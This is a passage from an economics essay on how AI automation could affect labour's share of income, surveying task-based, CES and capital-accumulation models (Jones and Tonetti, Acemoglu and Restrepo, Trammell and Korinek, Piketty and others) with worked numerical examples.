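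The reliability of this result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half the pace given in those answers, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. There would then be little evidence of a strong force in labour's favour that automation had to offset. The direction of each effect follows from σ_T being below one, but the size of the effects since 1950 is much less certain.

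### Three long-run outcomes

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including some in research. Labour's eventual share depends on how good machines become at the last few tasks.

| | Tasks left to people | Long-run labour share | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None after some date | 0% | Explosive |
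| Baseline | A fraction that shrinks towards zero | About 64% | 19% a year, or explosive if all machines improve as fast as computers |
| Incomplete automation | 3% for ever | 100% | 0.5% a year |

The last row is a pure case of Baumol's cost disease. Machines become so good at 97 percent of tasks that the output of those tasks costs almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to the 3 percent that people do. Growth falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be half a percent a year.

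The three outcomes differ greatly, but if automation continues at its historical pace, output follows almost the same path in all of them for about 75 years. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), income per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 15 percent above it by 2060. GDP figures from the next few decades would therefore not show which outcome is coming. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, the outcomes diverge sooner, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

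The baseline looks like Cobb-Douglas with an α of 0.36, but the constant comes from the balance of the two forces. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and assume that machines' productivity relative to people's is proportional to (1−i)^μ as they approach the hardest task, where 1−i is the fraction of tasks that are harder still. Capital's share then settles at

1/(μ(1−σ_T))

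With σ_T at 0.3 and μ at 3.93, capital's share is 36 percent. (The March draft lists μ as 3.46, which would give 41 percent, and lists 3.93 for a neighbouring parameter. The two values seem to be swapped.) If AI were better than past machines at the hardest tasks, so that μ was 2.5, capital would get 57 percent and labour 43 percent.

Neither the amount of capital nor the amount of labour appears in this formula. Once firms have finished reassigning tasks, someone looking only at aggregate data would conclude that the elasticity between capital and labour was one. This result depends on the power law, much as Jones's 2005 derivation of Cobb-Douglas did. Since Jones and Tonetti chose μ to fit capital's share from 1950 to 2023, the 36 percent is no more an independent prediction about AI than CBO's 40 percent.

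### Bottlenecks within jobs and between sectors

The same reasoning applies within a single job. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one failed step can ruin the whole product. Suppose a job has ten steps, a worker gets each one right 90 percent of the time, and the product is worth 100 dollars if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. The product's expected value is 35 dollars, and it rises to 59 dollars if machines do five of the steps perfectly. Raising the success rate on one human step from 90 to 99 percent then adds 5.90 dollars instead of 3.50.

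Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add that the worker also has more time for each remaining step. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), they conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual indices of jobs' exposure to AI overstate displacement because they add up tasks as if they were separate. They also find that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together, even when the technology improves smoothly. A job could therefore change little for years and then lose many tasks at once.

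Jones gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, since they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can do the whole job. Neither case shows what happens to labour's share of national income, because radiologists' pay can rise while hospitals' spending on scanners and software rises faster.

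Workers who lose their tasks also move into other tasks, which makes those tasks less scarce. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector. The two sectors are complements, so extra intelligence adds less and less. In education, for example, AI can improve the teaching materials, but someone still has to manage the classroom. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers crowd into physical ones.

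In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise at first because total output grows, then fall because the crowding outweighs the growth. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the automation phase and then level off. If the sectors substitute for each other more easily, wages fall more steeply when automation is nearly complete, but once AI does all the intelligence work, they can keep growing as AI expands.

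They simulate wages, not the labour share. But if the sectors are complements and AI keeps getting cheaper, the intelligence sector's share of income must shrink towards zero. The rest goes to the physical sector, where workers split it with the owners of buildings, vehicles and robots, so labour's share could still end up lower than it is today.

Labour's share can also fall first and recover later. *AI and Scale* (2026), which models the fixed cost of training an AI system for computer vision, finds this pattern as the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI drops from above one to below it.

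### Whether the last bottleneck will be human

This helps workers only if some of the scarce tasks need them. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will limit growth after 2030 but expects them to be mostly things like energy. On this view, general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of this decade and do whatever human work growth still requires, so a low σ_T will no longer protect wages. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is much more sceptical about rapid growth, but it also points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. If land becomes the scarce input, the income goes to landowners, and most statistics count it in the capital share.

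In reply, Jones and Tonetti list work they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them. Another reply is that firms can build more power stations and machines when these are scarce, but can't increase the number of workers in the same way. With σ_T below one, the share of income going to power stations and machines falls again as firms build more of them.

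But that reply fails once machines can do the human task at a reasonable cost. If a robot carer costs 10 dollars an hour and works as well as a person, no human carer can earn much more than 10 dollars, however badly people need care. The reply also never applied to land. The labour share rises in the long run only if machines stay bad or expensive at some tasks that people can't do without. That is an assumption about technology, and it doesn't follow from complementarity.

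Complementarity may even speed up the automation of those tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from data generated whenever anyone performs it. Because tasks are complements, a lot of effort goes into the bottlenecks. That effort generates data about them, and eventually machines learn to do them too. In the model, automation outpaces Baumol's cost disease, and in the long run machines do almost everything.

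In this model, wages rise for a while and then stagnate, because the gain from cheaper automated tasks exactly offsets the loss of tasks done by people. When owners can also reinvest in more machines, output grows explosively while wages stay flat, so labour's share must go to zero. If the tasks were good enough substitutes for one another, machines would concentrate on the tasks with plenty of data, people would keep the others, and wages would grow without limit.

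With a fixed stock of capital, the fraction of tasks left to people declines only as a power of time, so the last tasks are automated slowly. Farboodi and colleagues' result also depends on human work producing data that machines can learn from. That seems a safe assumption for processing insurance claims, but for looking after a confused patient overnight, the data would have to come from recordings that few families would allow, or from robots that can learn from their own attempts.

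## The case that machines replace labour and its share falls towards zero

Many economists who write about AGI assume that machines will eventually do every kind of work at a reasonable cost, including the tasks that would otherwise keep labour scarce. Cobb-Douglas seems unable to represent that case, because it gives zero output without people, however many machines there are. A CES function with σ above one allows output without people. In the earlier economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, if σ were 1.5, the machines would still produce about 6 units of output with nobody at work.

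But human labour's share can fall sharply even with σ at one and fixed exponents if some machines count as workers, as in the earlier example of nine AI workers per person.

### Machine workers inside Cobb-Douglas

With M machine workers, each as productive as a person, the function in that example is

Y = A K^α (L + M)^(1−α)

With α = 0.4, people receive 6 percent of income, the owners of the machine workers get 54 percent, and the owners of ordinary equipment get 40 percent.

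The wage depends on the amount of equipment, K. If K stays the same, ten times as many workers share it and the wage falls by 60 percent. If K also grows tenfold, so does output, and the wage doesn't change. People then receive 6 percent of the new income, which is the same amount they earned before.

Trammell and Korinek work out when firms would build such machines. In their version, a unit of capital can serve either as equipment or as θ machine workers, so a machine worker costs 1/θ. Building one pays once

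K/L > α/((1−α)θ)

With α = 0.4, firms build robots that can each do one person's job only if capital per worker exceeds two-thirds of the cost of a robot. If capital per worker is 300,000 dollars and a robot costs a million, firms don't build any. They start if the cost falls below 450,000 dollars, or if capital per worker rises above about 667,000. So if the economy keeps accumulating capital, wages eventually rise enough to make robots worth building, even if the robots never improve.

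Past that point, people's share of income is

1/(1 + θK/L)

Labour's share is 60 percent at the threshold, 43 percent once capital per worker has doubled, and 13 percent once it has grown tenfold. Past the threshold, people and capital are perfect substitutes at the margin, because firms can use capital to build machines that do workers' jobs.

More capital no longer raises the wage either, because part of it goes into robots that compete with workers. The wage grows with general technology, A, and falls as robots become more productive. If robots do 10 percent more work per dollar each year, A has to grow by 4 percent a year to keep the wage from falling.

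### Piketty and the accumulation of capital

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty predicted a rising capital share with an argument that doesn't depend on robots. Capital's share of income equals its rate of return times the ratio of capital to income. In the long run, that ratio equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If a country saves 12 percent of its income and growth slows from 3 to 1.5 percent, its capital rises from four years' income to eight. Capital's share then rises unless the rate of return falls by at least half.

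How far the return falls depends on σ, because capital's share is proportional to (K/Y)^(1−1/σ). If capital's share starts at 30 percent, doubling the ratio of capital to income raises it to 38 percent when σ is 1.5 and lowers it to 24 percent when σ is 0.75. Piketty's argument therefore holds only if σ is above one. Semieniuk (2016) reports in *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution* that Piketty inferred a range of 1.3 to 1.6 by looking at data in which capital's share had risen along with the ratio of capital to income.

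The best-known reply is by Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*. It begins with depreciation. Part of what a machine earns only pays for its own replacement, and nobody can consume that part. Piketty's figures are net of depreciation, while nearly all published estimates of σ are gross. Suppose depreciation is 5 percent a year and the gross return on capital falls from 10 to 8 percent. The net return then falls from 5 to 3 percent, so a drop of a fifth has become a drop of two-fifths. Returns fall faster in net terms, and the net elasticity is always lower than the gross one:

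net σ = gross σ × (net capital share / gross capital share)

Rognlie estimates that the ratio of capital's net share to its gross share in the United States was 0.74 in 2013. At that ratio, accumulation raises capital's net share only if the gross elasticity is above 1.35. Piketty's range corresponds to gross elasticities of about 1.8 to 2.2. Of the 31 sources in Chirinko's survey, five have a gross elasticity above one, and only two remain above one after conversion to net elasticities.

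Piketty also argued that slower growth widens the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate, which helps old fortunes outgrow the economy. But slower growth also lowers the return, because capital rises relative to income. Rognlie calculates that, with a return of 7.5 percent and growth of 2.5 percent, slower growth narrows the gap unless the net elasticity is above 3.

The other half of the reply is about housing. In the seven largest rich economies, housing's contribution to the net capital share rose from about 3 percentage points in 1950 to nearly 10 by 2010. The contribution of everything else fell until the 1970s and then recovered, but not to its 1950s level. Much of the income from housing is rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. It is also hard to see why a general abundance of capital would raise the share of housing alone. Rognlie prefers the opposite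 explanation, that land and building became more expensive and people spent more on housing because they couldn't easily do with less of it.

House prices also distort the measurement of σ. Semieniuk points out that a plot of land is worth its rent divided by the rate of return. If the return falls from 6 to 5 percent, the price of the plot rises by 20 percent, and Piketty's measure records more capital even though no capital has been produced. Without housing and foreign assets, the ratio of capital to income shows little or no upward trend in the eight countries with data.

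These are strong objections to Piketty's account of the past. They don't rule out a higher σ in the future, but the point about depreciation will matter more if chips and software make up more of the capital stock. Suppose capital receives 70 percent of gross output, and 40 percent of gross output goes to replacing worn-out and obsolete machines. Labour then receives 30 percent of gross output but 50 percent of net income.

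### When labour is no longer a bottleneck

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept that Piketty was wrong about the past but think he will be right about the future. Until now, extra hammers have lost value when there weren't enough workers to use them, so accumulating capital has raised wages and lowered returns. Once robots can do the workers' part, they argue, capital will stay useful as it accumulates, and its share of income will rise towards 100 percent.

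They support the first half of this with evidence on innovation. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots one percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers one percent more efficient. Yet most innovation has saved labour. If capital could already sustain growth on its own, better technology should also have accelerated growth, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate.

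In Trammell and Patel's argument, labour's share can fall towards zero without machines taking every job. The argument requires capital to be abundant and every good to have a machine-made version that buyers accept as a fairly close substitute. People could still work, perhaps for very high wages, but income would be distributed roughly as wealth is now. On the Gini scale, where zero is perfect equality and one means a single person has everything, the US is at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63.

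Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share can rise a long way without reaching 100 percent. Savers add machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a machine has to earn 33 percent of its price each year. If σ is above one but finite, each additional machine earns less than the last, so accumulation may stop while labour still has a substantial share.

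In the economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, if σ is 1.5 and a machine costs one unit of output, each machine initially earns a return of 40 percent of its cost. As the number of machines grows, the return falls towards a floor of 6.4 percent.

| Return a machine has to earn | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|
| 33% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 0% |

At 5 percent, the required return is below the floor, so accumulation never stops. The same technology therefore gives almost any labour share, depending on how fast machines lose value.

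However, the 33 percent hurdle leaves out one effect of obsolescence. A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less, which also makes adding capital cheaper. Suppose the price of machines falls by 20 percent a year. After eight years a machine costs about a sixth of what it did, and 33 percent of that is 5.5 percent of the original price, which is below the floor. If progress continues at that pace for all machines, obsolescence delays the fall in labour's share but does not prevent it.

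Albrecht also says labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. That is too strong, because in Trammell and Korinek's model the wage stays positive after people and capital become perfect substitutes at the margin.

Trammell and Patel want a global, progressive tax on capital. Albrecht objects that such a tax would lower wages for as long as people still earn them, because savers who insist on a certain return after tax would fund fewer machines for people to work with.

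### The race between automation and investment

Labour's share can also go to zero when tasks are strong complements. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require and let machines do a growing fraction of them, Φ. In any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. Workers are scarce and earn more than machines as long as capital per worker is above Φ/(1−Φ). Once automation raises that threshold above capital per worker, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines directly. A worker then earns the same as a unit of capital.

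In one of their examples, with ten machines per worker and a task elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. At that point labour's share is about 9 percent, although people are still needed for the remaining tasks.

Investment works in the other direction, since more machines per worker make people scarce again. The long-run result depends on which is faster. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, which include a task elasticity of 0.5, a fully automated economy grows by 18 percent a year, and their formulas give these outcomes:

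| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Constant |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a collapse | 0% |

(The paper's main text gives a long-run labour share of 100 percent for cases like the 12 percent row. That must be a slip, because wages that grow more slowly than output imply a share of zero, as the derivation in its appendix does.)

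At the historical pace of automation, which their simulations set at 1 percent a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages fall sharply but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

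These simulations greatly understate the uncertainty about how low wages would go after full automation. Trammell and Korinek show that past data on output and wages can't determine that level. Korinek and Suh assume that one worker is equivalent to one unit of capital in every automated task, but another assumption would fit the same history and imply a different wage.

### Higher wages with a vanishing share

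*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a labour share of zero and average wages higher than today's. In its model, AGI means that computing power can replace any human work, though the amount needed differs between tasks. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, which is probably true of energy production, logistics and science. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality or literature, is supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

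As computing power grows, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = B (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and B is output per unit of computing power. The sum appears whatever production function the economy started with, including Cobb-Douglas. People's share is H/(Q+H), which goes to zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. All human brains together perform perhaps 10^28 at most.

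Like the carer competing with a robot, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and that cost doesn't grow with the economy. It would fall if better algorithms kept reducing the computing power needed for each task, but Restrepo assumes that these reductions eventually level off.

Restrepo thinks much supplementary work may stay with people, and Fortune (2026) reported the paper as an argument that most jobs will survive because they aren't important enough to automate. But keeping this work doesn't protect labour's share, because firms leave it to people only while people cost less than the computing power needed to do it.

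Average wages can rise for the same reason that immigration can benefit the existing population. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants whose skills differ from those of existing workers. Workers who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose, but existing workers' total wages rise, provided returns to scale are constant and capital and labour are the only inputs. If output grows a hundredfold and labour's share falls from 60 to 3 percent, total wages still rise fivefold.

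Better robots can also lower wages in a model where robots produce goods on their own and people work with equipment in a separate Cobb-Douglas sector. When robots improve, investors move capital out of equipment and into robots, so each person has less equipment to work with. If α, the exponent on equipment, is 0.4, a 10 percent improvement in robots lowers wages unless people become at least 6.7 percent more effective.

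There is weak evidence that wages have gained from a falling labour share in the past. *Resolving the automation paradox* attributes about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. The calculation uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the estimated gain depends on whether capital is measured in dollars or cents, which shouldn't affect the result.

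### Land, human services and computing power

Land and other natural resources could limit how far machines multiply, but this would do little to protect labour's share. Natural resources currently receive less than 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek consider a Cobb-Douglas function in which land's share stays at 5 percent and all other inputs receive 95 percent. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and machines can replace people, the economy grows by 20 percent a year, and labour's part of the 95 percent shrinks towards zero. If land were a gross complement to the other inputs, its share would rise towards 100 percent instead.

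Scarce land also makes falling wages more likely. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which a fixed resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow historical pace of automation. But Trammell and Korinek find that wages can keep rising as long as people and machines remain imperfect substitutes. With a land share of 5 percent and progress only in machines, wages keep rising if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20.

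Work that only people can do protects labour's share better. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical task always needs people, and combines physical and cognitive work in a Cobb-Douglas function. As AI takes over the cognitive work, labour's share settles at the exponent on physical work. If that exponent is 0.2, people keep 20 percent of income for ever. The share stays constant because the model again assumes unit elasticity, this time between physical and cognitive work. If the two were gross substitutes, people's share would still fall to zero.

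Customers might also insist on a person for some services even if machines do them equally well. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Labour's share then depends on the fraction of income that people spend on such services as they get richer. If that fraction stays at 10 percent, labour's share can't fall much below 10 percent. But total spending on these services can stay the same or grow while the fraction goes to zero. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero since cars and motorboats replaced them, although both now do a much smaller part of the work.

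Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if machines did the work much better, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. That is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport, where spectators want to see what people can do. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people by law, and Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing if enough jobs were reserved. In their simulation of a policy that limits automation to maximise wage growth, the economy loses little output at first but eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

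Finally, machine workers need computing power, and there isn't yet enough of it to replace most people. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so at the same pace there would be one virtual worker per human worker after about seven years and nine per human worker after about ten years. This would take longer if software is less efficient than the brain or chip production slows down. Physical work would also need robots.

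## The case that automation changes the exponents themselves

Arguments that labour's share will rise or vanish have mostly depended on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Economists who model automation task by task think it affects labour's share mainly through a different channel. In their simplest models, machines that take over human work raise the exponent on capital, so labour's share can fall even if σ stays at exactly one.

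### Zeira's result

This approach goes back to Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which studies inventions that reduce the labour needed for production but require more capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out a simple version in which output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks. With 100 equally important tasks it looks like this:

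Y = A (X₁ × X₂ × … × X₁₀₀)^(1/100)

Here X₁ is the amount of the first task, and so on. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once someone has invented a machine for a task, one unit of capital can also produce one unit of that task.

Suppose capital performs a fraction β of the tasks. Firms spread the capital evenly over those tasks and the workers evenly over the rest, so each automated task gets K/(100β) and each human task gets L/(100(1−β)). Substituting these amounts gives

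Y = A (K/(100β))^β (L/(100(1−β)))^(1−β)

The denominators don't depend on K or L, so they can go into a constant, B:

Y = B K^β L^(1−β)

This production function is Cobb-Douglas, and capital's exponent is the fraction of tasks that capital performs. If tasks have different weights, the exponent is the combined weight of the automated tasks.

If capital does 40 of the 100 tasks, labour receives 60 percent of income. If firms automate six more, the exponents become 0.46 and 0.54, and labour's share falls to 54 percent. An economist with data from either period alone would correctly estimate that σ is one, but might wrongly conclude that technology can't affect labour's share.

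Peretto and Seater (2007), in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*, get a similar effect without dividing production into tasks. In their model, firms choose when to reduce labour's exponent, and no invention makes either input more productive.

Zeira's model fits the historical record poorly. In the version by Aghion and colleagues, long-run growth in output per worker equals the growth rate of A divided by 1−β. If A grows by 1.2 percent a year, output per worker grows by 2 percent when machines do 40 percent of tasks and by 12 percent when they do 90 percent. Two centuries of automation should therefore have produced accelerating growth and a capital share approaching 100 percent. Zeira later acknowledged the problem with labour's share in Nakamura and Zeira (2018), *Automation and Unemployment*. Something must have offset the effects of automation, and there are two main candidates.

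### Cheaper capital as an offset

Aghion and colleagues assume a task elasticity, σ_T, below one. They get the same formula for the shares as Jones and Tonetti's later model, in which automation raises capital's share and more plentiful machines lower it. The shares stay constant if

growth of β/(1−β) = (1−σ_T) × growth of K/L

This example uses the earlier starting point, where σ_T is 0.5, machines do two-thirds of tasks, there are six machines per worker, and the labour share is 60 percent. In this example, machines per worker grow by 3 percent a year for 20 years.

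| Tasks done by machines after 20 years | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 67 of 100 (no new automation) | 73% |
| 73 of 100 | 60% |
| 78 of 100 | 46% |

Automating about one task in a hundred every three years keeps labour's share of income steady, but automating five more in a hundred over the whole period lowers it by 14 percentage points.

In this model, automation acts like making workers more productive while taking away some capital, because firms spread the same machines over more tasks while the same workers concentrate on fewer. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year and technology doesn't otherwise improve. Capital's share rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. But if automation is too fast relative to investment, capital's share goes to 100 percent.

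### New tasks as an offset

The other candidate is that people keep finding new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the examples of engineers and clerks in the nineteenth century and of software developers more recently. They distinguish three effects of technology on labour demand, which they measure by the wage bill, meaning total pay:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks from workers, which lowers labour's share.
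- Productivity: production becomes cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks.
- Reinstatement: new tasks appear in which people have an advantage, which raises labour's share.

In the 100-task economy, automating six tasks cuts labour's share by a tenth, so wages rise only if output grows by more than about 11 percent. Whether output grows that much depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace.

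| Machines per worker | Cost of a machine relative to the wage, before automation | Change in output | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | +2% | −8% |
| 4 | 17% | +11% | −1% |
| 10 | 7% | +17% | +5% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the one in the top row "so-so" because these displace as many workers as brilliant technologies but save little money. They gave automated customer service as an example, and in 2019 they suspected that several uses of AI were also so-so.

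The table holds the stock of capital fixed. Restrepo (2023), in the review *Automation*, notes that average wages must rise in an efficient economy if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost. Even then, labour's share falls to 54 percent, and some groups of workers can lose.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's basic model, new tasks replace old ones, so six new human tasks that replaced six machine tasks would raise labour's share from 54 percent back to 60 percent. If the new tasks were added to the old ones instead, it would take 15, which would give people 69 of 115 tasks. Reinstatement works only if people do the new tasks. If AI did all 15 from the start, labour's share would drop to 47 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have an advantage in new tasks. That assumption was reasonable for industrial robots, which do a narrow range of things, but it is much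 less certain for an AI system that can learn a new task as quickly as a person can.

### The US decomposition

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects for the United States from industry data. For each industry, they first calculated how much wages and capital costs should have changed labour's share, using an elasticity of 0.8. They attributed the rest of the change to tasks, counting it as displacement if it was negative over a five-year window and as reinstatement if it was positive.

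| Annual rate, per person | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

The remaining effects, from shifts between industries and from changes in wages and capital costs, were small. In the first period, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly cancelled out. In the second, the gap between them of 0.35 points a year reduced labour demand by about 10 percent in total, proportionally the same as a fall in labour's share from 60 to 54 percent. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labour demand by about 30 percent.

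To test whether the ordinary σ channel could account for these changes in industries' labour shares, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how much more productive machines or workers would have had to become if no tasks had moved between them. The required gains were several times larger than those the economy actually had.

Displacement in one industry doesn't have to lower labour's share of national income. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between 1850 and 1870, labour's share of US farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. But activity moved to industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo find no comparable shift after 1987, because the expanding service industries had about the same labour share as manufacturing.

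### Elasticities inside tasks, between tasks and in the aggregate

*Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* challenges the automation account on the ground that most estimates of σ are around or below one. At those values, cheaper capital can't lower labour's share. Restrepo replies that σ describes how firms respond to prices with a given technology, whereas displacement comes from a change in what machines can do. Displacement lowers labour's share in the firms and industries that automate, whatever σ is.

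Part of the confusion arises because "substitution" can refer to several things. A welding robot is a near-perfect substitute for a welder, so the elasticity within the task of welding is close to infinite. Welding is a poor substitute for painting, so the elasticity between those tasks is close to zero. The σ that economists estimate for a firm or a country is a mixture, because it also reflects the tasks that firms hand over to machines when wages rise.

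Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, assume that capital and labour are perfect substitutes within each task, but that one task cannot substitute for another. They rank tasks by how much capital it takes to replace a worker. If these amounts follow a power law, as in earlier derivations of Cobb-Douglas, the aggregate production function is Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one. Its exponents stay constant even as firms automate more and more.

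Suppose a product costs 100 dollars, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to machines, and the required capital halves in every task. Under the power law that fits these shares, firms automate 24 percent of the remaining human work. Now suppose instead that the improvement is confined to machines for that newly automated work. With wages and rental rates unchanged, the costs are:

| | Before | All machines improve | Only the newly adopted machines improve |
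|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | $60 | $45.50 | $45.50 |
| Machines in tasks already automated | $40 | $20 | $40 |
| Machines in newly automated tasks | – | $10.30 | $10.30 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 47% |

Firms automate the same tasks in both cases, but labour's share falls only in the last column, so automation doesn't always change the exponents. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result that automation lowers labour's share applies when the machines already in use don't change. AI's effect also depends on whether it makes already automated work much cheaper, which a count of the tasks it takes over wouldn't measure.

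Drozd and colleagues suspect that information technology fits the case in the last column. Adding a chip and some software takes a fixed amount of work and lets a manufacturer simplify the rest of the machine. The benefit is greatest for complicated machines, which tend to be the ones that could do tasks people still do.

Combining firms with fixed proportions can also give an aggregate elasticity below one. In Martinez (2019), *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, each firm has machines that can do a certain fraction of its tasks, and it needs a fixed number of workers per machine. As in Houthakker's model, higher wages make the economy more capital-intensive only by causing some firms to shut down, in this case the least automated ones. For a particular family of distributions of automation across firms, the aggregate production function is CES with σ between zero and one. σ is higher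 when more capital is in firms close to shutting down.

Labour's share in this model depends on just two kinds of firm:

labour share = (fraction of tasks people do in the most automated firm) / (fraction they do in the least automated firm still operating)

If people do 30 percent of tasks in the most automated firm and 50 percent in the least automated, labour's share is 60 percent. If new machines reduce the most automated firm's figure to 27 percent, labour's share falls to 54 percent. If the oldest factories then close, so that people do 45 percent of tasks in the least automated firm that remains, labour's share returns to 60 percent.

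A later version, *Putty-Clay Automation* (Martinez 2021), concludes that labour's share can recover fully from a wave of automation once the new technology has spread, even if nobody invents new tasks for people. But the recovery is slow, so it would offset little of the fall in labour's share over the few years that most AI forecasts cover. The fall is permanent if new technology spreads more slowly than it used to.

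### Can data test the theory?

A theory with this many offsetting forces can explain almost any change in labour's share. In the 100-task model, a fall in the share from 63 to 58 percent over a few years would imply that machines went from doing 37 tasks to doing 42. Any history of labour's share would fit the model, because the number of automated tasks is inferred from the share.

The results of the more elaborate models also depend on assumptions that economists are free to choose. Aghion and colleagues call their condition for constant shares a knife-edge. In a simulation that alternates between 30 years of automation and 30 years without any, they roughly reproduce a recent US combination of slow growth and a high capital share. They acknowledge that other parameter values can reverse the direction in which capital's share moves next. Nakamura and Zeira assume that labour's share never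 falls to zero, and derive the condition that the cost of machines must then meet. Because they also assume that firms adopt every new task, they need an elasticity of substitution between tasks above one, while Aghion and colleagues assume one below one.

The theory therefore requires separate measurements of who does which tasks. These barely exist, so Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT. Restrepo, who helped develop the theory, says researchers can't yet tell clearly what share of workers' tasks firms automated over the past ten years, or whether automation has accelerated since the 1980s.

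Acemoglu and Restrepo's US figures don't fill the gap, because displacement and reinstatement are both residuals. Suppose firms in an industry gain market power and raise prices by 5 percent without changing how they produce. Labour's share drops from 60 to 57 percent, and the method counts this as displacement although no task has moved from workers to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that changing markups would distort their estimates. They also assume that no industry both automates and creates new tasks in the same five-year period. If some did, the estimates understate both displacement and reinstatement.

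They did compare the residuals with outside evidence. Industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more automated machinery had larger shifts against labour between 1987 and 2017. Industries with more new job titles and emerging tasks had shifts in labour's favour. These patterns held after adjusting for Chinese imports and offshoring. This is good evidence that automation and new tasks account for part of the residual, but it doesn't show how much.

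Studies of particular machines provide more direct evidence, much of which Restrepo reviews. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied robots in US industries, using advances made in other countries so that conditions in the US industries were less likely to explain the results. Going from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised an industry's value added by 12.5 percent, cut employment by about 6 percent and lowered labour's share by 5 percentage points. French manufacturers that adopted robots increased value added by 20 percent and employment by 10 percent, with no change in average wages, and labour's share fell by about 4 percentage points. Studies of Spanish and Danish firms found similar patterns. For a wider set of technologies, including specialised software, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute half of the fall in labour's share across 49 US industries between 1987 and 2016 to automation, after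 allowing for markups.

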